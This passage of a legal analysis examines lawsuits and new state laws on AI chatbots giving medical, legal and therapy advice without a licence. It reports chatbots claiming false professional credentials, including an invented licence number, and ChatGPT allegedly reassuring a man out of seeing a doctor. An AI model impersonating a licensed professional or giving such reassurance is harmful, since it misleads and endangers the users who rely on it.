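- OpenAI violated a statute, here the state's ban on practising medicine without a licence.
- The violation caused his injury.
- The injury was of the kind the statute was meant to prevent.
- He belongs to the group of people the statute protects.

OpenAI would then have to prove that it had taken due care, so the presumption does not settle the case. It still helps someone suing over a chatbot, because chatbots have no established standard of care, and the plaintiff can rely on a licensing law instead of having to propose one.

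The second condition is the difficult one. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient said that an unlicensed chiropractor had left her paralysed. New York's highest court held that the missing licence was not in itself evidence of negligence. The licensing law was meant to protect her from unskilled treatment, so she had to prove that the treatment was unskilled. New York's legislature later reversed that rule. OpenAI could make the same argument in California, since a licence would not have changed what ChatGPT wrote. Winters's best reply is that a doctor told about groin tenderness in a man who had barely moved for weeks would probably have considered a blood clot. That is a strong argument, but it requires proving negligence in the ordinary way, which relying on the missing licence was supposed to avoid.

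Winters's lawyers also plead a second statute in case the first fails, a California law that bars AI systems from implying they hold a health licence. They say it took effect around January 1, 2026, more than five months after Winters went to hospital. Unless the court applies it retroactively, it can't set the standard for what ChatGPT wrote in 2025. OpenAI may also argue that a California licensing law shouldn't protect Winters, who lives in Florida, because states generally treat medicine as practised where the patient is.

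California allows unlicensed people to provide some health services if they disclose that they have no licence and avoid certain acts. These include recommending that someone stop a prescribed drug, and wilfully diagnosing and treating a person in a way that risks serious harm. An unlicensed healer who told a client "You can stop taking this drug" would lose the exemption, even if the disclosure met every requirement. Texas's exemption for legal software has no such limit on the content a product may give customers.

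### The older tests applied to the new cases

Judges in the older cases looked at whether a service applied expert knowledge to one person's facts, what expertise it claimed, whether customers relied on it and what notice it gave. The table compares the new cases on these four points, using the plaintiffs' allegations and the companies' stated defences.

| | Nippon Life v. OpenAI | Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies | Winters v. OpenAI |
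|---|---|---|---|
| Applied to one person's facts | Drafted motions about her settlement | Suggested depression, offered an assessment | Diagnosed a disorder, wrote a care plan |
| Claim of expertise | Passed the bar exam | Medical degree, British and Pennsylvania licences | Confident tone, no stated licence in the passages quoted |
| Reliance | Dismissed her lawyers, filed the motions | None alleged | Stayed in a recliner, put off seeing a doctor |
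| Notice | Terms tell users not to rely on it | Disclaimers in every chat | "ChatGPT can make mistakes" |

ChatGPT did more for Dela Torre than the bankruptcy program did for Jayson Reynoso in the Ninth Circuit case, because it composed arguments from her account of events. But the Ninth Circuit also relied on the seller's boasts about its program, and Nippon's case is weaker on that point. Nippon mentions ChatGPT's bar exam score but doesn't allege that the score persuaded Dela Torre of anything. Pennsylvania has the opposite problem, because its case involves a blatant claim of expertise but very little treatment.

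In *GPT, Esquire*, Pierga (2026) applies a reliance test from *Togstad*, a Minnesota ruling that a lawyer takes on a client by giving advice that a reasonable person would rely on. Pierga concludes that a human who helped Dela Torre as ChatGPT did would probably have been practising law without a licence. The conclusion is sound, but *Togstad* is an odd basis for it. That test decides when a licensed lawyer owes someone a duty, and it was reasonable to rely on the man in that case partly because he was a lawyer. It is less clear that a reasonable person would trust ChatGPT over the lawyer who had negotiated the settlement.

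None of the three complaints alleges that an employee read the conversation and shaped the reply, so all three depend on whether software alone can cause its owner to violate a licensing law, a question the Ninth Circuit left open.

### No licence to lose

The insurance doctors John Murphy and Richard Fallon also argued that their decisions were not medical practice, and lost. Medical boards could act against them because both were licensed. Emilie had no licence to suspend, so the Pennsylvania board had to go to court, as it would against an unlicensed healer.

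An unlicensed adviser lacks a safeguard that works before anyone complains. A doctor whose employer wants more refusals can say no, because the doctor's own career is at risk. OpenAI has said that more than 260 doctors commented on its models' health answers, but none of them signed the plan that kept Winters in his recliner, and none could lose a licence over it. The company has other reasons to be careful, including lawsuits and its reputation, but these apply to its whole business and seldom to a single answer.

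In other ways a chatbot is easier to police than a doctor. The letter of concern in Murphy's file could influence one reviewer at one insurer, whereas a court order against Character Technologies could change what every character on the platform claims about itself. The Arizona board had to collect twenty of Murphy's refusals, but a chatbot company may have a written record of every conversation. A regulator with those records could measure how often a chatbot claims a licence or tells people to avoid doctors, which no board can do for what doctors say in private consultations. Pennsylvania has not yet used such records this way, since its petition rests on a single conversation out of tens of thousands.

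Users can also lose legal protection because a chatbot has no licence. On February 10, 2026, according to Stanford Law School, Judge Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, let prosecutors see documents that a criminal defendant had produced with Anthropic's Claude. He held that lawyer-client privilege depends on a relationship with a licensed human who owes duties and can face discipline. On the same day, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman representing herself, reasoning that it was her own preparation for the case and the chatbot was only a tool. If courts agree with OpenAI that ChatGPT is just a tool, Dela Torre may keep her drafts private, but she had no adviser who owed her confidentiality.

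### The product liability alternative

Eran Kahana, who wrote the Stanford essay, thinks Nippon has chosen the wrong theory. He argues that licensing laws fit people who present themselves as lawyers, and that a court should instead ask whether OpenAI designed a defective product. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The alternative he proposes would refuse to give tailored legal conclusions, warn users about gaps in its knowledge of the local court, and undergo outside checks before release. Under this approach, a disclaimer could not excuse a dangerous design, and no judge would need to decide whether software can practise law.

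Kahana would also hold the company responsible for what it built rather than for each sentence the chatbot produces. Otherwise, he warns, every conversation could become a lawsuit. In Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*, he cites two March 2026 verdicts against Meta. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety, and the court ordered $375 million in penalties. A California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube after finding that their features had caused addiction and mental health harms.

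Those verdicts show that claims about design can get past Section 230 and persuade a jury. They are only loosely comparable to Nippon's case, though Kahana calls the legal setup identical. New Mexico's was a consumer protection case, and the California jury considered features such as endless scrolling, which can harm a user whatever the posts contain, whereas the harm from Dela Torre's motions came from their content. In *Garcia*, the judge allowed product claims about the app's design but not about the ideas its characters expressed, and a wrong legal argument seems closer to an idea than to a design feature.

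A more basic obstacle is that Illinois generally does not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, and Nippon's loss consists of legal bills. Product liability suits Winters's case far better, because he suffered a bodily injury and most of his complaint rests on defective design and failure to warn.

The alternative design also has a drawback. If ChatGPT refused every question about diagnosis, it would not have told Winters to stay in his recliner, but it also could not help someone describing a stroke, which ChatGPT Health recognised every time in the Mount Sinai test. A narrower rule would be easier to defend. GPT-4o could have been built to stop reassuring a user who reported repeated dizzy spells and tell him to see a doctor.

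Product liability applies only after someone has been hurt. Pennsylvania's licensing law allowed the board to act on a conversation that harmed nobody. That is a good reason to keep using licensing law against false credentials, even if defective-design claims prove better for injuries.

### The objection that users were helping themselves

OpenAI's simplest defence is that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do it. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) summarised OpenAI's position as that Nippon should complain about the people who misuse ChatGPT. Courts can already penalise those people. Pierga reports that a Missouri appeals court penalised one self-represented litigant $10,000 over an appeal that cited invented cases, and a Michigan federal court fined another $2,900. In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the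 federal appeals court that covers Illinois, declined to punish a litigant it suspected of citing invented cases, but reminded people without lawyers that accuracy matters.

People who represent themselves brought half of the new cases in the federal appeals courts in 2025, and some courts now offer their own chatbots to guide them. Depending on its wording, an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois could take help away from many people who have done nothing like what Nippon accuses Dela Torre of doing. Nippon, an insurer with its own lawyers, would benefit most.

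But the right to represent oneself has never protected people who help someone else do it. Kalish says a friend who gave Dela Torre the same advice would plainly have broken the law. Florida let Marilyn Brumbaugh's customers handle their own divorces but barred her from choosing their forms, and New York can prosecute Upsolve's volunteers for giving free advice to people who will answer lawsuits themselves. OpenAI has to show why software should have more freedom than those volunteers, and access to justice alone isn't reason enough, because they offered it too.

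OpenAI has a stronger point about control. When United told Florence Corcoran's employer plan that she did not need to stay in hospital, the family faced a bill if they ignored the decision. ChatGPT had no power over Dela Torre's settlement or Winters's treatment. Both could have ignored its advice at no cost, and Dela Torre's lawyer and Winters's family were telling them the opposite. ChatGPT could only persuade them, so Winters's lawyers have to prove that its design made it unusually persuasive. They point to its memory of his symptoms, its reassuring tone and its appeals to his faith, such as "God did not design your body to endlessly fail".

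## Laws and regulators' positions on AI advice

Pennsylvania's medical board and Nippon Life both sued under licensing laws written for people. Since 2025, American legislators have also written laws for AI. Some bar a chatbot from claiming to hold a licence. Others bar companies from offering a service, usually therapy, unless a licensed person provides it, and a few let an AI system do work reserved for licensed professionals under state supervision. How much a company is protected by telling users "this is information, not advice" depends on which kind of law applies.

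### Laws against claiming a licence

California has long made it a crime for unlicensed people to use words that imply they hold a health care licence. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), those rules explicitly covered only people and corporations. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends them to anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses such words in its advertising or output. It also bars wording that implies advice "is being provided by a natural person in possession of the appropriate license". Winters's lawyers cite the bill in their complaint against OpenAI.

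If a chatbot tells a user "you can stop taking this drug" and adds "this is information, not advice", AB 489 does not apply, because the chatbot has not claimed to be licensed or to be a human doctor. The law would not apply without the notice either. If the chatbot introduces itself as "Dr. Jenna", it breaks the law even with the notice, because each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. The law therefore deals well with false credentials but does not address bad advice from a chatbot that is identified as one. It also covers only health care, so it does not stop a chatbot from claiming to be a lawyer.

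AB 489 does not define "implies", and a confident diagnosis might imply a licence even if the chatbot never mentions one. The *CHATBOT Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in Congress in March, would define the term for health care, law, finance and accounting. Its definition of "imply" includes "authoritative and conclusive recommendations, advice, or guidance" of a kind that users would expect only from a professional. It excludes "general information" and procedural guidance that is not specific to the user's circumstances.

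Under this bill, the notice would help a company only if it were true. The answer "You can stop taking this drug", given without qualification to someone who has described their prescription, looks authoritative and conclusive, whatever the company calls it. "Some people can stop this drug, but ask your doctor first" probably does not. A company could comply by training its model to hedge every sentence, which would make some answers safer and others only vaguer.

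The bill also has a drafting problem. It prohibits output that implies a licence "and" falsely implies that a licensed human provided or checked it. Read literally, it would not prohibit a chatbot from claiming its own licence while admitting to being software. The sponsors can hardly have wanted that, and changing "and" to "or" would fix it. Unlike AB 489, the bill would let an injured person sue for their losses or up to $5,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A separate federal bill, the *SAFE BOTs Act*, would bar chatbots from telling minors that they are licensed professionals.

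The original version of the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263* (2025) was much broader. It would have barred a chatbot's operator from letting it give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Because the bill covered information by name, an operator could hardly have defended itself by calling the output information. But explaining the law in general terms is not practising law, so the bill amounted to a functional test with a right to sue.

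A New York State Bar Association committee supported the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026). In Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), Oliver Roberts, a law teacher who also runs an AI company, argued that the sponsors had presented a broad restriction on chatbots as a ban on impersonation. He expected companies to switch off anything close to legal help, which would hurt people without lawyers most. He also pointed out that the bill exempted developers who license a model to another company, although they control most of what the model does.

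Roberts is right that the title did not match the text, and that an operator could not easily tell in advance which answers the text would prohibit. He is less convincing when he calls the comparison with a human adviser unworkable, because judges made the same comparison for Brumbaugh's typing service and Frankfort's bankruptcy program.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263-A* (2025), as amended by its sponsors in May 2026, says an operator may not "knowingly permit" a chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious professional. Telling users that they are talking to software would not be a defence. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day. The amendment removed the private right to sue, along with liability for an ordinary assistant that gives tailored advice but claims no credentials.

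The new version also excuses an operator if the impersonation results from a user "intentionally circumventing the terms of service" or the operator's safeguards. That is fair to a company that took precautions against its product impersonating a doctor and had a customer deliberately get around them. The exemption suits Character.AI badly, because a user who creates a psychiatrist character there may already have broken the company's terms, and thousands of other people can then talk to the character. The company could argue that it is exempt because the creator broke its terms, even though it did not enforce them. New York could answer that the model, not the user, generated the false licence number.

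The bill did not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* records that it went to the Senate's rules committee on June 5, 2026, and MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) reports that legislators adjourned that week.

### Laws against AI therapy

Illinois restricts the service itself rather than what companies claim about it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids any company to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy" to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients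 or detect their emotions, and they must approve any treatment plan it drafts.

If a user tells an app about panic attacks and gets breathing exercises, a weekly plan and a daily message asking how it went, the app is plainly meant to improve the user's mental health. The state could fine the company up to $10,000 per violation, even if the company called the plan "information".

But the Act exempts self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy". The label matters here, because a company that never mentions therapy meets that last requirement. It would still have to persuade the state that an app that adapts to one person is "self-help material", a phrase that suggests a book or a video. I expect a court would be sceptical if the app remembers the user's symptoms and revises the plan, but the Act does not settle the question.

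The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025) reported that many state laws do not cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which their makers do not market for therapy. Nevada's 2025 ban applies to systems specifically programmed to provide mental health care. As a result, an anxiety app designed by psychologists may have to leave a state, while its users can still turn to a general assistant that was not designed to treat anxiety.

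More states followed in 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, and *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 2026) adds Illinois and Nevada. Only six of the seven ban the service itself. Tennessee only forbids companies to present an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, so a chatbot there can counsel people as long as it claims no qualification. Vermont's law stops companies from offering mental health services without a professional. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), it makes exceptions for supervised research and for medical software that a professional recommends.

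Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) quotes a January 2025 advisory from California's attorney general, which states that only human professionals "are licensed to practice medicine in California". If a chatbot's answers amount to medical practice, its maker has no licence to apply for. But an advisory does not bind a court, and this one leaves a company free to argue that its answers are not medical practice. Delaware went further in 2026 with a statute that, according to the law firm Cooley, bars any "nonhuman entity" from using titles such as doctor or nurse, obtaining a medical licence or practising medicine in the state.

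Bans on the service are also more open to free-speech challenges than bans on false credentials, which resemble ordinary fraud rules. Illinois restricts who may provide therapy and takes no side on what a therapist should say, so its law is more like the New York licensing rule that survived in *Upsolve* than the Colorado rule that fell in *Chiles*. But therapy consists of talking, so a judge who treats chatbot output as speech would probably require Illinois to justify the ban with evidence.

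### Permission on conditions

Utah, by contrast, lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules for a company that agrees to supervision. In January 2026 the office did so for Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that state and federal law do not technically allow AI to renew prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signalled it did not plan to step in.

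The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) runs for twelve months. Before the AI discusses a prescription renewal, Doctronic must tell the user its name and contact details, that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data, and how to complain to the state. The user must acknowledge these disclosures. Every month the company must report how many requests the AI accepted and refused, and how often reviewing doctors agreed with those decisions. It may not mention the agreement in its advertising without permission, and either side can end it at any time.

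Under the most important clause for patients, the agreement "does not waive or modify any legal remedies available to any individual harmed". Telling a patient that a renewal is information, not advice, would not help Doctronic, because it asked for the waiver on the basis that the work is reserved to professionals, and the patient keeps every claim that existed before. Texas did nearly the reverse when it exempted legal software that carries a notice, since it asked software makers for no reports.

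The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the state to suspend the pilot. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) quotes the board's worry that patients might "remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years" without seeing a doctor. Outside researchers had also found flaws in Doctronic's public chatbot, although the renewal system has separate safeguards. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for stronger protections.

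State officials answered the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They kept the pilot going and, according to Manatt Health, pointed out that a doctor was still checking every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They also promised to consult the board about later health agreements. They argue that the pilot saves patients money and time, especially in rural areas with few doctors.

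The board's concern about missed check-ups deserves more weight than the concern about wrong refills, because a renewal can be correct on paper for a patient whose condition has changed. The planned review of 250 renewals in each class of drug is also small for detecting rare errors. Even if the doctors found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent, by the rule of dividing three by the number of cases. That rate may be tolerable for a blood pressure tablet but too high for a drug with dangerous interactions. Still, nobody reports such figures for the renewals that busy clinics now approve, so Utah will at least learn something. If the agreement runs its full term, Doctronic owes the state a final report in early 2027.

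Utah has made similar agreements with Legion Health, for renewing psychiatric medicines, and with the mental health chat app ElizaChat. It regulates other mental health chatbots mainly through disclosure. According to Quartz (2026), Utah's 2025 law allows them to talk to people if they disclose that they are software and protect what users tell them. A company could therefore face fines in Illinois for an app it can lawfully sell in Utah.

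Few other states have tried supervised permission. Texas created an AI sandbox that took effect in January 2026, but Manatt Health found no public report of anyone using it. Bills in Idaho and Iowa would have licensed AI systems themselves, with a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice, provisional two-year licences and regular audits, but both legislatures adjourned without passing them. The bills resembled Haupt's suggestion of licensing a system before it advises without supervision.

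In law, the Utah Supreme Court's sandbox remains the main example. The court later tightened the sandbox's entry rules, and the number of approved companies fell. In 2025 the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute published a white paper urging states to rewrite their unlicensed-practice rules so that AI tools could help people without lawyers. Thomson Reuters sells legal AI, so it has a commercial interest in such changes, but the court administrators who joined it see many litigants who have no help.

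| Measure | What it does | Enacted or introduced | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 | Bars AI from implying a health licence | October 11, 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| Tennessee | Bars presenting AI as a mental health professional | April 1, 2026 | In force since July 1, 2026 |
| New York S7263-A | Would bar impersonating licensed professionals | Amended May 26, 2026 | Not passed in the 2026 session |
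| Federal CHATBOT Act | Would bar implying a professional licence | March 18, 2026 | Referred to a House committee |
| Delaware HB 191 | Bars AI from health titles and from practising medicine | 2026 | Enacted |
| Illinois | Bars therapy without a licensed professional | August 2025 | In force since August 2025 |
| Nevada | Bars AI built to provide mental health care | June 2025 | In force since July 2025 |
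| Maine | Bars AI therapy | April 13, 2026 | In force since July 29, 2026 |
| Colorado | Bars AI therapy | June 3, 2026 | In force since August 12, 2026 |
| Vermont | Bars AI from providing mental health services independently | June 17, 2026 | In force since June 17, 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Bars therapy without a licensed professional | June 22, 2026 | In force from June 2026 (Manatt Health) or January 2027 (Becker's) |
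| Utah and Doctronic | Permits AI prescription renewals on conditions | January 6, 2026 | Twelve-month agreement |

### The FTC's order against DoNotPay

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and does not license anyone, so it looks at what a company promises. It alleged that DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check its legal output.

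DoNotPay settled with the FTC, which made its order final in early 2025. The company had to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The order let it keep drafting documents, and the company would probably comply if it called the same output "legal information" and made no comparison with lawyers.

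That is the proper scope for a rule about deception, and it fits the views of Andrew Ferguson, the commissioner who doubted the value of enforcing lawyers' monopoly. It also means the order encourages firms to use the label. A product can be honestly labelled and still be bad, and to act against one the FTC would need a different theory, such as an unfair practice that causes substantial injury.

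The agency has since subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in October 2026. The reported subjects were safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, so the investigation may never address professional advice.

### The FDA and a product's intended use

A company's description of its product has the most legal effect under federal medical device law. Software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and many devices need the FDA's clearance before sale. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" closely follows the statute's wording.

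A company's disclaimer is evidence of whether its product is a device, but it does not decide the question. Cooley explains that the FDA also considers the product's design, advertising and actual use. In a 1992 case about latex gloves, a federal court held that "it is not enough for the manufacturer to merely say" that it did not intend to sell a device. Cooley adds that a disclaimer may even show that the company knew the law.

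OpenAI's work with doctors on triage makes its description of the product harder to defend. The FDA could reasonably see a product that sorts emergencies from minor complaints as intended for diagnosis.

In 2016, Congress excluded some software from the legal definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Another covers software that gives recommendations to health professionals, if they can review the reasons for themselves. On January 6, 2026, the day before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the FDA issued looser guidance on both exclusions. The guidance gave makers of wearable devices more room to describe a measurement as a wellness feature. The FDA also said it would generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

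Neither exclusion covers a chatbot that tells a patient to go to hospital, because the subject is disease and the reader is not a professional. The same sentence can therefore be regulated when a patient reads it but exempt when a doctor does. The Oxford trial supports treating patients differently from doctors, because its participants were poor at picking the right suggestion from those the chatbot offered.

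Even so, the FDA may choose to leave such a product alone. For years, its policy on medical apps has listed software that may be a device but that the agency does not intend to pursue, including symptom checkers that suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a provider. OpenAI might benefit from that policy, but the FDA can withdraw it, whereas only Congress can change a statutory exclusion.

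Some companies accept having their AI products regulated as medical devices. In June 2026 UpDoc announced FDA clearance for an AI product that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their medicine doses within limits set by their clinician. Manatt Health describes it as the first clearance for a patient-facing product built on a large language model. UpDoc can advertise a function that OpenAI disclaims, but the FDA had to examine it first.

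European law also starts from the purpose that the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions and advertising. But the EU's medical device regulation covers software that provides "information" used to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and puts most of it in a class that requires an outside assessment. A company would therefore not avoid the regulation by calling its triage tool "information, not advice", and would have a stronger argument if it said that it did not intend the tool for medical use.

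### Financial regulators

Financial regulators have mostly applied existing duties to firms that use AI. In 2017 the SEC's staff told robo-advisers, which give automated investment advice, that they owe clients the same fiduciary duty as human advisers. In June 2024 FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reminded its members in Regulatory Notice 24-09 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. If a broker's chatbot recommends a fund to a retail customer, the broker is responsible for the recommendation, and Regulation Best Interest would still apply even if a disclaimer called it information.

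In 2023 the SEC proposed going further by requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. The industry objected that the proposal would cover ordinary spreadsheets, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025.

These statements concern firms that are already registered. They do not settle whether a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot is an investment adviser when a subscriber lists their savings and asks what to buy. The subscription is arguably compensation, and the answer is personalised, so *Lowe* would be a weak defence. The company's better argument is that it is not in the business of advising on securities, because investment questions are a small part of what people ask the chatbot.

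In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has declined to write special rules for AI. After Which? tested general-purpose chatbots in 2025, the FCA warned that people who follow their advice do not have access to the Financial Ombudsman Service or the industry compensation scheme. Savers who follow a bank's targeted suggestion can complain to the ombudsman. For authorised firms, British law counts only a personal recommendation as advice, but a wider definition applies to everyone else. An AI company without authorisation could therefore be treated as giving advice more easily than a bank.

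The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates EU market regulators, also distinguished between regulated firms and public AI tools. In 2024 it told investment firms that they must act in clients' best interests whatever tools they use, including when employees consult a public chatbot without the firm's approval. In 2025 it warned consumers that public AI tools are not obliged to act in their best interests and that nobody supervises these tools as advisers. The warning is accurate, but it leaves customers to protect themselves, much as a notice does.

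### Cheap help and thin enforcement

The usual objection to banning a service, that people will lose help they can afford, applies strongly to therapy. The Star reported that some apps had blocked users in states with bans. It also quoted the head of Earkick, a mental health chatbot app, as saying that the millions of people using such tools are "not going back". A randomised trial of Therabot, a specially built chatbot, gives the objection some support (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025). Over four weeks, people with depression who used Therabot reported about a 51 percent fall in symptoms, a much larger improvement than people on a waiting list had.

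The Therabot trial shows that a well-designed product can help, although it compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is easy to beat. It does not show that an unsupervised app is safe, because researchers watched the conversations and could intervene. Illinois would not let a company offer Therabot to the public without a licensed professional conducting the therapy. Vermont's allowance for research is a better design, because it lets a company gather the evidence that might justify changing the law.

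IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a release from the state's licensing department, presented the law as protecting therapists' jobs as well as patients. Critics of licensing have always suspected that protecting jobs is a motive. That motive does not make the law wrong, since the danger to a suicidal user is real, but it is a reason to ask for evidence about who has lost access to help.

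Laws against false credentials largely avoid this objection. A user loses nothing useful if a chatbot can no longer invent a licence number.

Enforcement is a problem for these measures. Illinois's maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation could put a small app out of business, but it would matter to a large company only if the state counted many conversations as separate violations. Under New York's amended bill, an operator could have paid at most about $5.5 million for a full year of violations. AB 489 depends on health licensing boards, whose staff are used to investigating individual practitioners. Manatt Health counted about 20 state bills in 2026 on liability for harm from AI, none of which had passed at the time of its count. In most states, an injured user still has to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law.

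Cooley attributes the FDA's inactivity on chatbots to timing and limited resources, not to a lack of authority. States may also hesitate because of federal pressure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to look for ways to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order does not itself override any state law, and the Justice Department's first intervention concerned a Colorado law on discrimination, not professional advice. Colorado narrowed that law within weeks and passed its ban on AI therapy the following month.
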